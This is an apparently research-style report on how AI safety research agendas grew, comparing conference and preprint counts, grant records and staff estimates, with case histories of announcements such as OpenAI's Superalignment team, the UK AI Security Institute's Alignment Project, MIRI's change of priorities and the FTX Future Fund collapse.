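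Another weakness of conference counts is that some of the apparent growth around 2024 is work that would previously have appeared in a blog post. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of interpretability research on language models, describes this change among researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which usually means reverse-engineering a model's internal computations. Until mid-2023 they mostly used blogs, online forums and invitation-only workshops, and some people in the wider alignment community opposed publication because it might speed up dangerous AI. They then began submitting to academic conferences.

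### Which agendas the papers belong to

Both conference counts sort safety papers into almost the same list of subdomains.

| Subdomain | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Silva's ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training (training models to behave as intended) | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model) | 298 | 127 |
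| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 18 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 19 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of idealised agents) | 27 | 37 |
| Policy, strategy and AI welfare | 36 | 28 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
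| Model organisms (models given a flaw on purpose, for study) | 5 | 3 |
| Biorisk | 3 | 1 |

Silva also has 104 papers in two categories that the other count lacks, on evaluating harms and on outside audits.

Adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain at the three conferences from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring, and scheming and deception started from almost nothing.

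Red-teaming and robustness show how much an agenda's size depends on the classifier. Together they have 584 papers in one count and 549 in the other. But they are nearly equal at the three conferences, while red-teaming is more than three times as large as robustness in Silva's count. Some of this difference may be real, since Silva includes language conferences, where researchers often attack chatbots. However, a paper that attacks a model and then repairs the weakness could reasonably go in either category. If classifiers or authors gradually changed their habits, one agenda would seem to grow and the other to shrink.

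Only nine of the 2,328 papers are about control, despite the attention it gets within the field. The count is weak evidence of how much control research exists, because it leaves out workshops, technical reports, blog posts and papers that the conferences rejected. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* similarly says that counting labs' papers ignores quality and sometimes misses valuable research that isn't a paper.

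### How much of the growth grants can explain

The three-conference count also included a full-text search of the safety papers for connections to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A connection could be an author's employer or a credit in the acknowledgements. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had one, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. Nine papers are too few for a reliable baseline, but the rounded totals imply that about a third of all the safety papers before 2026 had a connection, so the share has clearly fallen.

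The 2026 sample had 945 more papers than the 2019 sample, and 145 of the additional papers were connected to an organisation or funder. Even if none of those 145 would have existed without that organisation or funder, they would explain only 15% of the increase.

The true proportion is probably somewhat higher. The compilers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, and a curated list of safety funders may not include the general science agencies that pay for much university research. Acknowledgements are also an incomplete record of support. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) used them to measure industry funding and got lower figures than a count based on authors' employers would give. It adds that AI research also receives non-financial support.

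Open Philanthropy, historically the field's main charitable funder, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers. That is twelve times as many as the next charity, but only about 5% of the safety papers. An acknowledgement also doesn't show that the grant made the paper possible, because some of these researchers would have done similar work with other money.

The distribution of growth across countries also suggests that grants from safety charities are not its main source. Under ETO's broad definition of AI safety research, the number of articles with Chinese authors grew by 365% from 2019 to 2024 and the number with Indian authors by 1,481%, compared with 66% for American authors. This evidence is only suggestive, because India started from a small base and the definition covers much work that a safety charity would never fund.

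Most recent growth therefore lies outside direct grants, but announcements could still have reached the people responsible for it. A student with a university stipend may choose interpretability because a famous lab promotes it, and the compilers would find no connection. The same is true of an applicant who loses a grant competition and does the project anyway, as the Swedish study of targeted calls suggests some do. Grants can also affect people they don't pay. Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work* (2024) describes a $737,000 grant to a group whose plans included free course materials on mechanistic interpretability. Someone who learned the subject from that course and later published a paper might not mention the group.

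### Money and papers by agenda

Comparing agendas requires sorting grants and papers in the same way, which the 2026 history of the field's research directions attempts to do. Its dataset contains 323 documented events from 2005 to June 2026, including 79 itemised grants worth $764 million. The history also counts preprints (papers that researchers post online without waiting for peer review) in each direction by searching titles and abstracts on the server arXiv for chosen phrases.

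| Year | All safety preprints | Interpretability | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | 69 | 25 |
| 2022 | 427 | 81 | 43 |
| 2023 | 890 | 125 | 275 |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 257 | 1,010 |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 657 | 1,777 |

The interpretability figure for 2025 happens to equal the conference total for interpretability over all years, but the two counts are unrelated.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give the kinds of answer people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it, and companies then adopted it as a standard way to turn a language model into a usable product. The number of RLHF preprints rose 71-fold in four years, yet the dataset contains no itemised grants for it, making it the clearest case of an agenda growing without a safety funder's support. Most of the later papers probably come from people who want better products and don't think of the method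 as safety research, so the growth is better evidence of commercial usefulness than of what safety funders endorsed.

Interpretability also seems to have grown with little money. Its preprints rose from 69 to 657 on just $1.04 million of itemised grants. The dataset's compiler calculated that it had about 37 times as many papers as would be expected from its funding at the field's average number of papers per dollar. Measured by preprints, however, interpretability grew slightly less than AI safety as a whole, which saw an 11-fold rise.

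The money figure is also much too low. The 79 grants average nearly $10 million each, which suggests that the compiler recorded few small ones. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research 2024* (2024) describes a grant of $1,095,017, more than the dataset's total for interpretability. Open Philanthropy had earlier recommended $562,128 for the same professor's work. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists $743,500 for interpretability at Stanford. Its *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research* (2024) describes another $1 million for a project partly about interpretability. With the $737,000 for the group that planned the course, these five grants total $4.1 million, which alone would reduce the gap from 37 times to about nine.

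Investment and salaries further narrow the gap between interpretability and the field's average. The interpretability company Goodfire raised $50 million, which the dataset keeps separate from grants because investors expect a return. Including such investment for every agenda would bring interpretability roughly in line with the average. That total would still omit the labs' own spending. If a lab employed 40 interpretability researchers at an assumed cost of $500,000 each per year, it would spend $20 million a year that would not appear in grant totals.

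Evaluations seem to show the opposite pattern, with $96.7 million in itemised grants, nearly all from 2024 and 2025. Much of this sudden increase comes from how multi-year budgets are recorded. The total includes $36.5 million for Canada's AI safety institute over five years and $19.7 million for Australia's over four, which together come to about $12 million a year if spread evenly. Such institutes also do work other than evaluation.

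The start date is also misleading. Britain committed £100 million (about $125 million) to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which dates from 2023 and is one of the largest employers of people who evaluate models. The dataset files this money under field-building, its category for things like training programmes and general funds. If the compiler had counted it under evaluations, as with Canada's and Australia's institutes, the evaluations total would have more than doubled and the funding would have had an earlier start date.

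Redwood Research, the organisation most closely associated with control, received large grants from 2021 but set out its control agenda only around 2023. The dataset shows the grants starting before control preprints took off, which makes control the agenda where money most clearly seems to come first. However, Open Philanthropy described the first $9.42 million as general support for a new organisation working on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems do what people intend. It gave another $10.7 million in 2022 and $5.3 million in 2023, also as general support.

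If the earlier grants are coded as control funding because of what Redwood did later, the funding will seem to have come about two years before the research, but the funder had not chosen control in 2021. The grants may still have mattered a great deal, because they kept together the people who later developed the agenda. That would be evidence for funding capable groups and letting them choose their topics, not evidence that a funder's priorities shape the field.

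More than half of the $764 million can't be assigned to a research agenda. Field-building accounts for $326 million, and another $84 million is mostly in mixed technical categories. Some of the field-building money pays for mentoring programmes, where many newcomers work on interpretability or control. One such programme, MATS, led 48 of the conference safety papers, more than any other organisation. If mentoring is one of the main ways agendas grow, the dataset counts much of the relevant money as field-building, so nobody can match it to the resulting papers.

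### Counting the researchers

Staff counts include people working inside labs, who don't appear in grant records. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people were working full-time on technical AI safety, compared with 300 in its author's 2022 estimate. The estimated number of people working on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects rose from 100 to 500.

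The number of technical staff appears to have doubled partly because the later list includes more organisations. The same 2025 spreadsheet gives each organisation's founding date and current staff. Those that already existed in 2022 had 386 of the 604 staff in 2025. If they had the same number in 2022, the total grew by 56%, or about 16% a year. They have probably grown since 2022, so the real increase is probably between 56% and 100%.

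Applying current staff numbers to every year since an organisation's founding produces larger errors for earlier years. For example, this method credits Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began. After a reader objected, the author agreed that the estimate of about 50 people for 2015 was too high. Another reader pointed out that the estimates for past years keep rising as the author discovers people who were already in the field then. If that pattern continues, the 2025 figure is also too low, perhaps by a third to a half.

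The figures for individual agendas are rougher still, because the spreadsheet puts each organisation in one category. All 40 people listed at Anthropic count towards interpretability. By this count, about 120 people work on interpretability, 100 on evaluations and 11 on control. Nearly half of the interpretability staff are at organisations founded in 2024, so companies and nonprofits were starting work on interpretability at about the time the number of papers on it was growing fastest. The spreadsheet doesn't show whether they were responding to the papers, an endorsement or a business opportunity.

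Even with these errors, the number of papers has clearly grown much faster than the number of staff. From 2022 to 2025, safety papers at the three conferences rose more than 15-fold, while the dedicated workforce at most doubled. This fits the finding that most recent papers have no connection to a safety organisation. The growth probably came from other researchers taking up the subject, existing work moving to conferences, and authors starting to describe existing work as safety research, but nobody has measured the proportions.

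### How much of the growth is relabelling

The best evidence that researchers relabel their work comes from interpretability. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020 to distinguish his approach to image models from a popular technique that highlights the pixels affecting a decision. When he and his colleagues turned to language models, others had been doing similar research on them since about 2016 and had held a popular workshop since 2018.

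According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many of those earlier researchers then began calling their own work mechanistic. The label helped them join a conversation that included students looking for advisers and funders looking for people to fund. Charities had given millions of dollars for research under that name.

By 2024 the term "mechanistic interpretability" had at least four meanings. The narrowest covered only research into the causal steps between a model's input and output, and the broadest covered all interpretability research. One well-known guide classed a technique as mechanistic but did not apply that label to the paper it credited with the technique.

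*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), by contrast, reports that academics have not broadly adopted the word. Neither work counts how many people changed their label, so both claims could be generalisations from researchers the writers know. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newer community with much of the real growth in interpretability. Their history shows that relabelling occurred and that researchers had reasons for it, but it gives no basis for estimating what share of the papers relabelling accounts for.

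Relabelling affects the preprint counts directly because they come from phrase searches. The dataset's compiler searched for "mechanistic interpretability" and two related methods, but dropped "interpretability" alone because it matched papers from all over machine learning. A researcher who starts calling their work "mechanistic interpretability" instead of "interpretability" can therefore add papers to the count without changing how they study language models.

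The compiler also widened the searches during the project, adding synonyms and searching abstracts as well as titles, so comparing an early version of the dataset with a later one would show growth that never happened. The final version avoids this by applying the same search to every year, but it uses current phrases and so misses older papers that described the same subject in other terms. For example, it finds very few papers on agent foundations before 2024, even though this is one of the field's oldest agendas, because the name is recent.

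A second kind of relabelling is to present work that makes models more capable as work that makes them safer. *Safetywashing* (2024) argues that many safety tests make this easy because their scores rise with a model's general ability. A team that trains a larger model can then report progress on safety. The paper recommends that people who publish a safety test also report how closely its scores track general ability, which would help readers spot such claims.

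Two of Silva's results limit how much relabelling there can have been. Silva scored how central safety was to each candidate paper and removed about 31% of them because it was only a side note. Safety also became more central to the papers as the field expanded, whereas the proportion of side notes should have grown if authors were increasingly adding a sentence about safety to unrelated work. However, a paper whose whole abstract had been rewritten would still pass, and agreement between Silva's two models was lowest on centrality.

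Ethics research also kept its share of accepted papers, at 5% to 7%, while safety's share rose 13-fold. If many ethics researchers had relabelled their work as safety, the ethics share should have fallen, unless newcomers replaced them. Any relabelled papers more likely came from general machine learning or reliability research, which overlap with safety and are much harder to separate from it than ethics is.

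A better test would follow individual researchers. Suppose someone published five papers on attacks against image classifiers before 2023 and five on red-teaming afterwards. If the later papers use similar methods, data and references, the agenda has gained five papers but very little new work, whereas new ways of attacking language models would show that the research itself had changed. An analyst could also delete an agenda's name from every abstract before classifying the papers. If the growth largely disappeared, much of it came from relabeling.

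Falling budgets would provide another test of whether an agenda's growth came from relabelling. *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, an essay on nanotechnology, asks what scientists would do if the field lost its funding. Its author's first reaction was that nothing would change, and that it is tempting to assume they would relabel their work again. If an AI safety funder dropped an agenda, and papers under that label stopped appearing within months while the same people kept publishing similar research, then part of the agenda's growth had come from relabelling.

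Such tests will be harder to run on future preprints because arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month on October 1, 2026. Large groups can get around the limit by having different authors submit, but a prolific researcher working alone may have to delay papers or post them elsewhere. The limit will therefore affect some agendas more than others, and it could explain a slowdown in preprints after September 2026. Conference counts avoid this problem but take longer to show a change.

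### What the order of events can establish

For the field as a whole, funding grew before the number of papers did. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to a peak of $81.7 million in 2021, three years before the big jump in conference papers. Grants take time to produce papers, so this delay is roughly what one would expect if the money caused the growth. But the same pattern could have appeared if the money had little effect and researchers entered the field in large numbers after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when language models became famous and much easier to study.

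When grants and papers both grow smoothly, their yearly totals can't show which leads the other. Suppose both double every year. The number of papers in any year will then be a constant multiple of grants in the same year. Papers two years later will fit just as well, with a multiplier four times as large, and so will papers two years earlier, with one a quarter as large. The data are equally consistent with money leading, papers leading and no lag. Only a departure from the trend, such as a sudden jump or fall, can help distinguish these possibilities.

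The jump between 2023 and 2024 stands out most, but yearly totals can't separate its possible causes. Over about 18 months just before it, ChatGPT became popular, governments founded safety institutes, labs announced new safety teams, and interpretability researchers started submitting to conferences.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 is a cleaner case because it was unrelated to the merits of AI safety research. FTX's charitable fund had given at least $18.7 million to AI safety that year before the money stopped. Individual groups lost money they were counting on, but safety preprints still doubled in 2023, so the field evidently did not depend on this funder for its short-term growth. However, papers in 2023 may have relied on earlier grants, and excitement over ChatGPT could have hidden a decline.

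The order of events is more useful for ruling out causes than for confirming them. Interpretability preprints doubled from about 34 in 2020 to 69 in 2021, before any of the five interpretability grants described above, so those grants can't have started the growth, though they may have sustained it later. This reasoning is less reliable for announcements, because people who expect a funder to favour an agenda can move into it before the funder announces anything.

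## Case histories of announcements by AI labs and funders

Yearly totals can't show why an agenda grew. The history of a single announcement can narrow down the explanations, because it includes what the speaker controlled, what they promised and whether the work had already started.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the computing power researchers need to train and test models. OpenAI controlled that compute and paid the researchers, so it could make the research grow by keeping its pledge. OpenAI also told successful machine-learning researchers outside the company who had never worked on alignment that it was time to switch.

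Scalable oversight was one of the team's main methods, but it wasn't new. The team's paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) cites work on it from 2022. Some of the team's growth was reorganisation, since OpenAI moved its existing alignment researchers into it.

That December, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, announced $10 million in funding for outside researchers. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered labs, nonprofits and individuals grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. According to a comment on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, at least half the money came from Schmidt's organisation, which would mean that OpenAI's announcement also influenced where another donor's money went.

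The team apparently never received the compute. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work, who said that the team never got close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. One of them said OpenAI never explained whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the last year. Even 20% in each year would have been a shrinking share of OpenAI's total compute as that total grew, because the pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023. If the total had doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been 2.5% of the total three years later.

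In May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, responded by emphasising rigorous testing of the models the company was developing, a different priority that was closer to evaluations.

By then, other researchers had taken up the team's ideas. In its paper, the team had tested whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI. Two months later, *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) was presented as a follow-up. It tried to improve the weak supervisor, partly by having AI systems debate each other. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) still used the team's name for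 the subject seven months after OpenAI had disbanded the team.

These papers show that outside researchers adopted OpenAI's problem and vocabulary, but not that they would otherwise have studied something else. Two of the later paper's approaches to scalable oversight, splitting a task into easier parts and staging debates between AI systems, are older than the Superalignment team.

Leike joined Anthropic, a rival lab, within weeks of leaving OpenAI and continued similar research there. The British government's AI Security Institute later put scalable oversight and debate high on its list of research topics. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had helped develop the debate method years before Superalignment existed, so the institute might well have favoured it anyway.

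Scalable oversight therefore probably grew in universities, at Anthropic and in the British government, even though OpenAI, which had promised it the most support, had withdrawn. The best rival explanation is that language models improved so quickly that checking their work became a practical problem for many more people. OpenAI's announcement may also have made the topic more respectable, and this effect could have outlasted the team.

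### Interpretability: goals, results and a change of method

In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set the goal of having interpretability reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He could hire people at Anthropic to work towards this, and he urged other labs to do more too.

Funders had backed the agenda years earlier. In April 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $16.6 million for alignment projects working with deep learning, the method behind today's large AI models. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists at least six academics working on interpretability among the recipients.

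Results also seem to have driven enthusiasm for the agenda. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2023 breakthrough in decoding combinations of neurons raised hopes, and tens of millions of dollars followed. The methods then worked less well on real language models than on simplified ones, and by 2025 many researchers were looking for alternatives.

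In 2025, the year of Amodei's essay, the number of interpretability preprints grew by a factor of 2.6, up from 2.1 in 2024. Growth for AI safety as a whole slowed from a factor of 2.5 to 1.7. This is what one would expect if the essay had attracted researchers to interpretability. But in March 2025, a month before the essay, Anthropic had published a new way of tracing a model's internal computations, which could have both encouraged Amodei and given other researchers something to build on. Monthly counts would be a better test, since the essay could not explain a rise before May.

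Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction in December 2025. Its leader, Neel Nanda, explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team had become less interested in completely reverse-engineering models and more interested in using interpretability on specific safety problems in current ones. Nanda's first example was Anthropic's study of whether its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 could detect when it was being tested. Research at a rival lab had therefore helped change his team's priorities before he announced them.

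Arb Research gave the new approach its own entry in its 2025 survey. The entry, *Pragmatic interpretability* (Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025), estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers were working on it. Nanda's announcement could hardly have recruited that many people in a few weeks. The entry also lists an Anthropic paper from March 2025 on detecting a model's hidden objectives. Much of the agenda was therefore existing work under a new label.

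Anthropic's interpretability team published an update on its own priorities in December 2026. Jack Lindsey reported in the update that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update is too recent to have affected other researchers' papers. Its influence may also be hard to separate from that of a striking result two months earlier.

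In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that neural networks are much easier to understand than researchers had thought. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimated that about 90% of these signals in one language model had a single main function. Many researchers had believed that a single neuron often represents several unrelated concepts. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* points out that Cammarata had previously been pessimistic about the field himself.

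In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi calls the result important but some of the reactions overblown. He quotes an observer who found that OpenAI staff who don't work on interpretability were ecstatic, while specialists were much calmer. If the number of interpretability papers surges in 2027, this result will be an obvious alternative explanation to any announcement.

Statements by labs therefore seem mostly to have come after results in interpretability, though Amodei's essay may have added to the field's growth. By May 2026, Anthropic was auditing a model before release with a method that turns the model's internal activity into readable text. But Amodei's goal of detecting most of a model's problems by 2027 will be difficult to check, because nobody can know whether such methods have met it without knowing how many problems they miss.

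### Government institutes that pay for their own priority

In 2023, governments began setting up institutes to evaluate advanced AI. The British one, now the AI Security Institute, is part of a government department. It conducts research, gives grants and hires staff, so when it says that evaluations matter, it can create some of the growth in evaluation research itself. In *The Alignment Project*, the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

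These jobs exist because the government paid for them. By Biggs's definition, this is a plan rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the number of jobs overstates how much the institute added to the agenda. If someone who tests models at a lab moves to the institute and the lab doesn't replace them, the number of people doing evaluations stays the same.

The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project and particularly welcomes proposals in the institute's priority areas. It asks applicants for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". That is the right test of whether a grant causes growth, but applicants have an incentive to claim they pass it.

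Evaluations began before the institutes existed. ARC Evals, a nonprofit project founded in 2022 and now known as METR, had already tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release. This gave governments a working example, so the agenda and the announcements probably influenced each other. The best alternative explanation for the agenda's later growth is that increasingly capable models made the tests seem urgent to labs and governments.

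Public commitments then created more demand for evaluations. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. A company with a threshold needs a way to tell whether a model has crossed it, and this is often an evaluation. Promises turned into requirements here, as Van Lente describes, although the companies might have tested their models anyway.

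The agenda's content has also changed. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and its recent work includes a lot of testing of whether models can carry out cyberattacks. It found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. A chart of evaluation papers or staff would show this work as further growth in the same agenda, even if some of the staff had stopped working on other risks.

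### Two funding calls in 2025

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend roughly $40 million on them within five months. Its *Request for Proposals* lists 21 topics and marks the ones the funder preferred.

| Open Philanthropy's preference | Number of topics | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Especially eager to fund | 8 | Control evaluations; models that pretend to be aligned during training; practical uses of interpretability |
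| No special mark | 10 | Making models forget dangerous knowledge; monitoring a model's internal activity |
| High bar for funding | 3 | More transparent model designs; conceptual work on AI risk; entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence |

Open Philanthropy said its list of research topics favoured areas its grant evaluators already knew and wasn't meant as a ranking of the most important research. It encouraged people who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply, and an initial application took only 300 words. It called the request for applications partly an experiment to learn how much demand for funding existed.

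The public can't tell how that experiment turned out, because Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published the total number of applicants or awards. Some recipients have announced their own awards. For instance, Granted AI's *AI safety research attracts funding from Open Philanthropy* (2025) reproduces a university notice that the computer scientist Huan Sun had won two grants. Such notices show where some of the money went, but not what the recipients would have studied without it.

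The Alignment Project, led by Britain's AI Security Institute, launched in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7.5% of the applications.

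Rejected applicants may contribute as much to a research agenda's growth as funded ones. In the Swedish study of targeted calls, unsuccessful applicants moved towards a call's topic about as much as successful ones. If one in ten of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applicants to the Alignment Project went ahead anyway, there would be about 74 additional projects, more than the institute funded. But nobody appears to have tracked what these applicants did next, and some of their projects may already have been under way.

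The winners include people from outside the usual AI safety organisations. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to controlling AI. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, Benjamin Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned AI system. John Duchi, a professor of statistics and electrical engineering, leads another project, on the data AI agents need in order to reflect people's honest preferences.

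These projects suggest that some researchers have moved into alignment, but an unfamiliar name on a list of winners isn't enough to show it. Surya Ganguli of Stanford, for example, won a grant with Eva Silverstein to make AI training more predictable, but he had already received an interpretability grant in Open Philanthropy's 2022 call. Their project tests a training method that Silverstein had already helped develop, so it may be new research on AI safety, an existing project described in new terms, or some of each. Another grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit that already worked on AI safety.

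How the call's organisers chose topics could help show whether the call caused growth. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, they said they had deliberately focused on areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". If those areas later grow quickly, the organisers are less likely to have been following an existing trend than if they had picked popular areas. But they also admitted that much of the detail on scalable oversight and debate reflected what their own staff and collaborators had worked on.

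The project's funding later reached £27 million when OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* says that the company's £5.6 million did not influence the selection process and increased the number of vetted projects that could be funded. At the average grant of about £450,000, the original £15 million would have covered around 33 projects, so the additional money may have paid for another 27. Comparing the lowest-ranked winners with the best of the 41 shortlisted proposals that missed out would also help show what the grants changed, though the announcement itself could have affected both groups.

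Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that the White House had called for similar research funding a week before the British launch. Researchers who entered the field that summer could have been responding to either government, or to the advances in AI that had prompted both.

Applicants also had reason to expect another round. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said in a February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, that the round would open that summer. The AI Security Institute set the same expectation on its web page *Our priority research areas*. The institute later wrote that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Anyone who had started preparing a proposal may therefore have changed research direction for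 a call that never opened.

Funders can also influence an agenda privately before announcing anything. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), describes how its staff encouraged some grantees to propose bigger plans. Staff also recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, the group most closely associated with AI control. That is more than $35 million a year, about four times Redwood's average from the same funder between 2021 and 2023. If control research now grows, the private conversations and the grant will probably have contributed more than the public statement about them.

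### MIRI's turn away from technical research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, did much to create agent foundations, the theory of idealised agents. In January 2024, it announced that policy and public communication would take priority over technical research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before AI became catastrophically dangerous.

MIRI's statement had more influence than its budget alone would suggest. MIRI was not a major funder of other groups, so it couldn't stop them from working on agent foundations. But when an organisation gives up a line of research it helped to found, newcomers may reasonably take that more seriously than a competitor's criticism. They may also lose a place to work and colleagues to learn from.

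But the decline had begun before MIRI's announcement. A record of events in the field lists few in agent foundations after 2021, when funders and researchers were turning to experiments on language models. This shift is the best rival explanation, since the success of language models could have both drawn people away from agent foundations and made MIRI pessimistic about finishing its research in time.

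Any further decline is hard to measure. Phrase searches miss most of the older papers on agent foundations, so a chart of the search results could make the agenda appear to start growing just as MIRI was leaving it. A better test would be to track the researchers who left MIRI and the people who cited their work, whatever terms they used.

Later funding calls also differed in how much they encouraged theoretical work. In 2025, Open Philanthropy set a high bar for conceptual research and entirely new approaches to superintelligence. A few months later, the Alignment Project invited mathematicians and economists to apply. Neither call was specifically about agent foundations, but people with the relevant skills could have responded to both, so any effect of MIRI's withdrawal would be hard to separate from the effects of these calls.

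### When the FTX Future Fund collapsed

The FTX Future Fund, which depended on wealth from the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, launched in February 2022 and said it hoped to give away at least $100 million that year. Its causes included AI safety, preventing pandemics and improving institutions. FTX collapsed in November, and the fund could no longer pay many of the grants it had promised.

By September 2022, the fund had committed roughly $160 million to all its causes. Identifiable grants to AI safety came to $18.7 million, or 12% of that total, and a broader estimate is about $32 million, or 20%. People sometimes compare the $160 million with the $18.7 million and mistakenly conclude that AI safety lost the difference, most of which was committed to other causes. Neither AI safety figure measures how much promised AI safety money never arrived.

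Measured by preprint counts, the field as a whole was still growing after the collapse. The counts are even less informative about any one agenda, because the loss was spread over many kinds of work.

Redwood received $6.6 million from FTX in July 2022, four months before FTX collapsed, but it also had large grants from Open Philanthropy, which could keep it going. A small group that relied on FTX alone might have closed before anyone noticed its research, so the survival of Redwood's agenda doesn't prove that the lost money was unimportant.

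A better test would compare researchers whose grants the fund had approved at about the same time, such as one paid in October and another due to be paid in December. Both had already responded to the fund's announcement, so if administrative delays explain the difference in timing, comparing their later work would show what the payment changed. An analyst would need to account for replacement grants, because Open Philanthropy invited people affected by the collapse to apply, and for money that some recipients had to return.

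### The announcements that people forget

In all six cases, the work had started before the announcement. OpenAI already had alignment researchers, ARC Evals was testing models before governments set up institutes, and FTX supported existing organisations. The people choosing priorities were also influenced by the research they knew, as Open Philanthropy and the Alignment Project's organisers said about their own lists. An agenda can therefore become a funder's priority because it has already grown enough for the funder's staff to know it well. If it keeps growing after the announcement, that is poor evidence that the announcement caused that growth.

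Some of the promised support didn't arrive as expected, including OpenAI's compute, many of FTX's grants and the Alignment Project's second round, so the amounts announced overstate what researchers received. Researchers may still have chosen topics, built collaborations or turned down other jobs because of these promises, and a study that measured only money paid would miss any such decisions.

These cases are a poor sample of announcements in general because they are among the most famous. People remember a successful announcement because others keep citing the agenda, and a spectacular failure because it makes the news. They are less likely to remember a small call for proposals that attracted few applicants. Suppose funders announce 20 priorities, of which 12 grow and eight do not. If people later remember nine that grew and two that did not, the success rate will appear to be 82% instead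 of 60%.

A history based on well-known cases probably makes broken promises look more common than they are. OpenAI's Superalignment team and the FTX Future Fund are famous partly because they collapsed, while grants that arrive on time and support the planned research rarely get as much attention.

A fairer study would start with a complete list of announcements before looking at outcomes. Open Philanthropy's 21 topics are a good starting point because the funder published its preferences while the call was open. An analyst could compare the eight favourites with the ten unmarked topics, matching them as closely as possible on growth before 2025. The sample is small, and the favourites may already have been more promising. But starting from the full list would prevent the analyst from leaving out favourites that failed to grow or unmarked topics that grew.

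## Which forecasts and indicators of agenda growth can be scored

Studying dated forecasts avoids some of the bias of studying famous announcements, because the forecaster committed before anyone knew the outcome. The forecasts also have to be precise enough to check. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, studied past forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them, partly because many were too imprecise to judge. "Interpretability will become a major field" is also too imprecise. Anyone could score "researchers will post at least 1,000 interpretability preprints in 2027" if the forecaster fixed the search terms in advance.

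### A projection of the AI safety workforce

McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, counted about 300 people working full-time on technical AI safety and projected 1,000 by 2030. He listed the organisations he knew of and assumed that each had grown steadily from no staff in its founding year to its size in 2022. He then fitted an exponential curve to the yearly totals, which rose by about 28% a year, and extended it.

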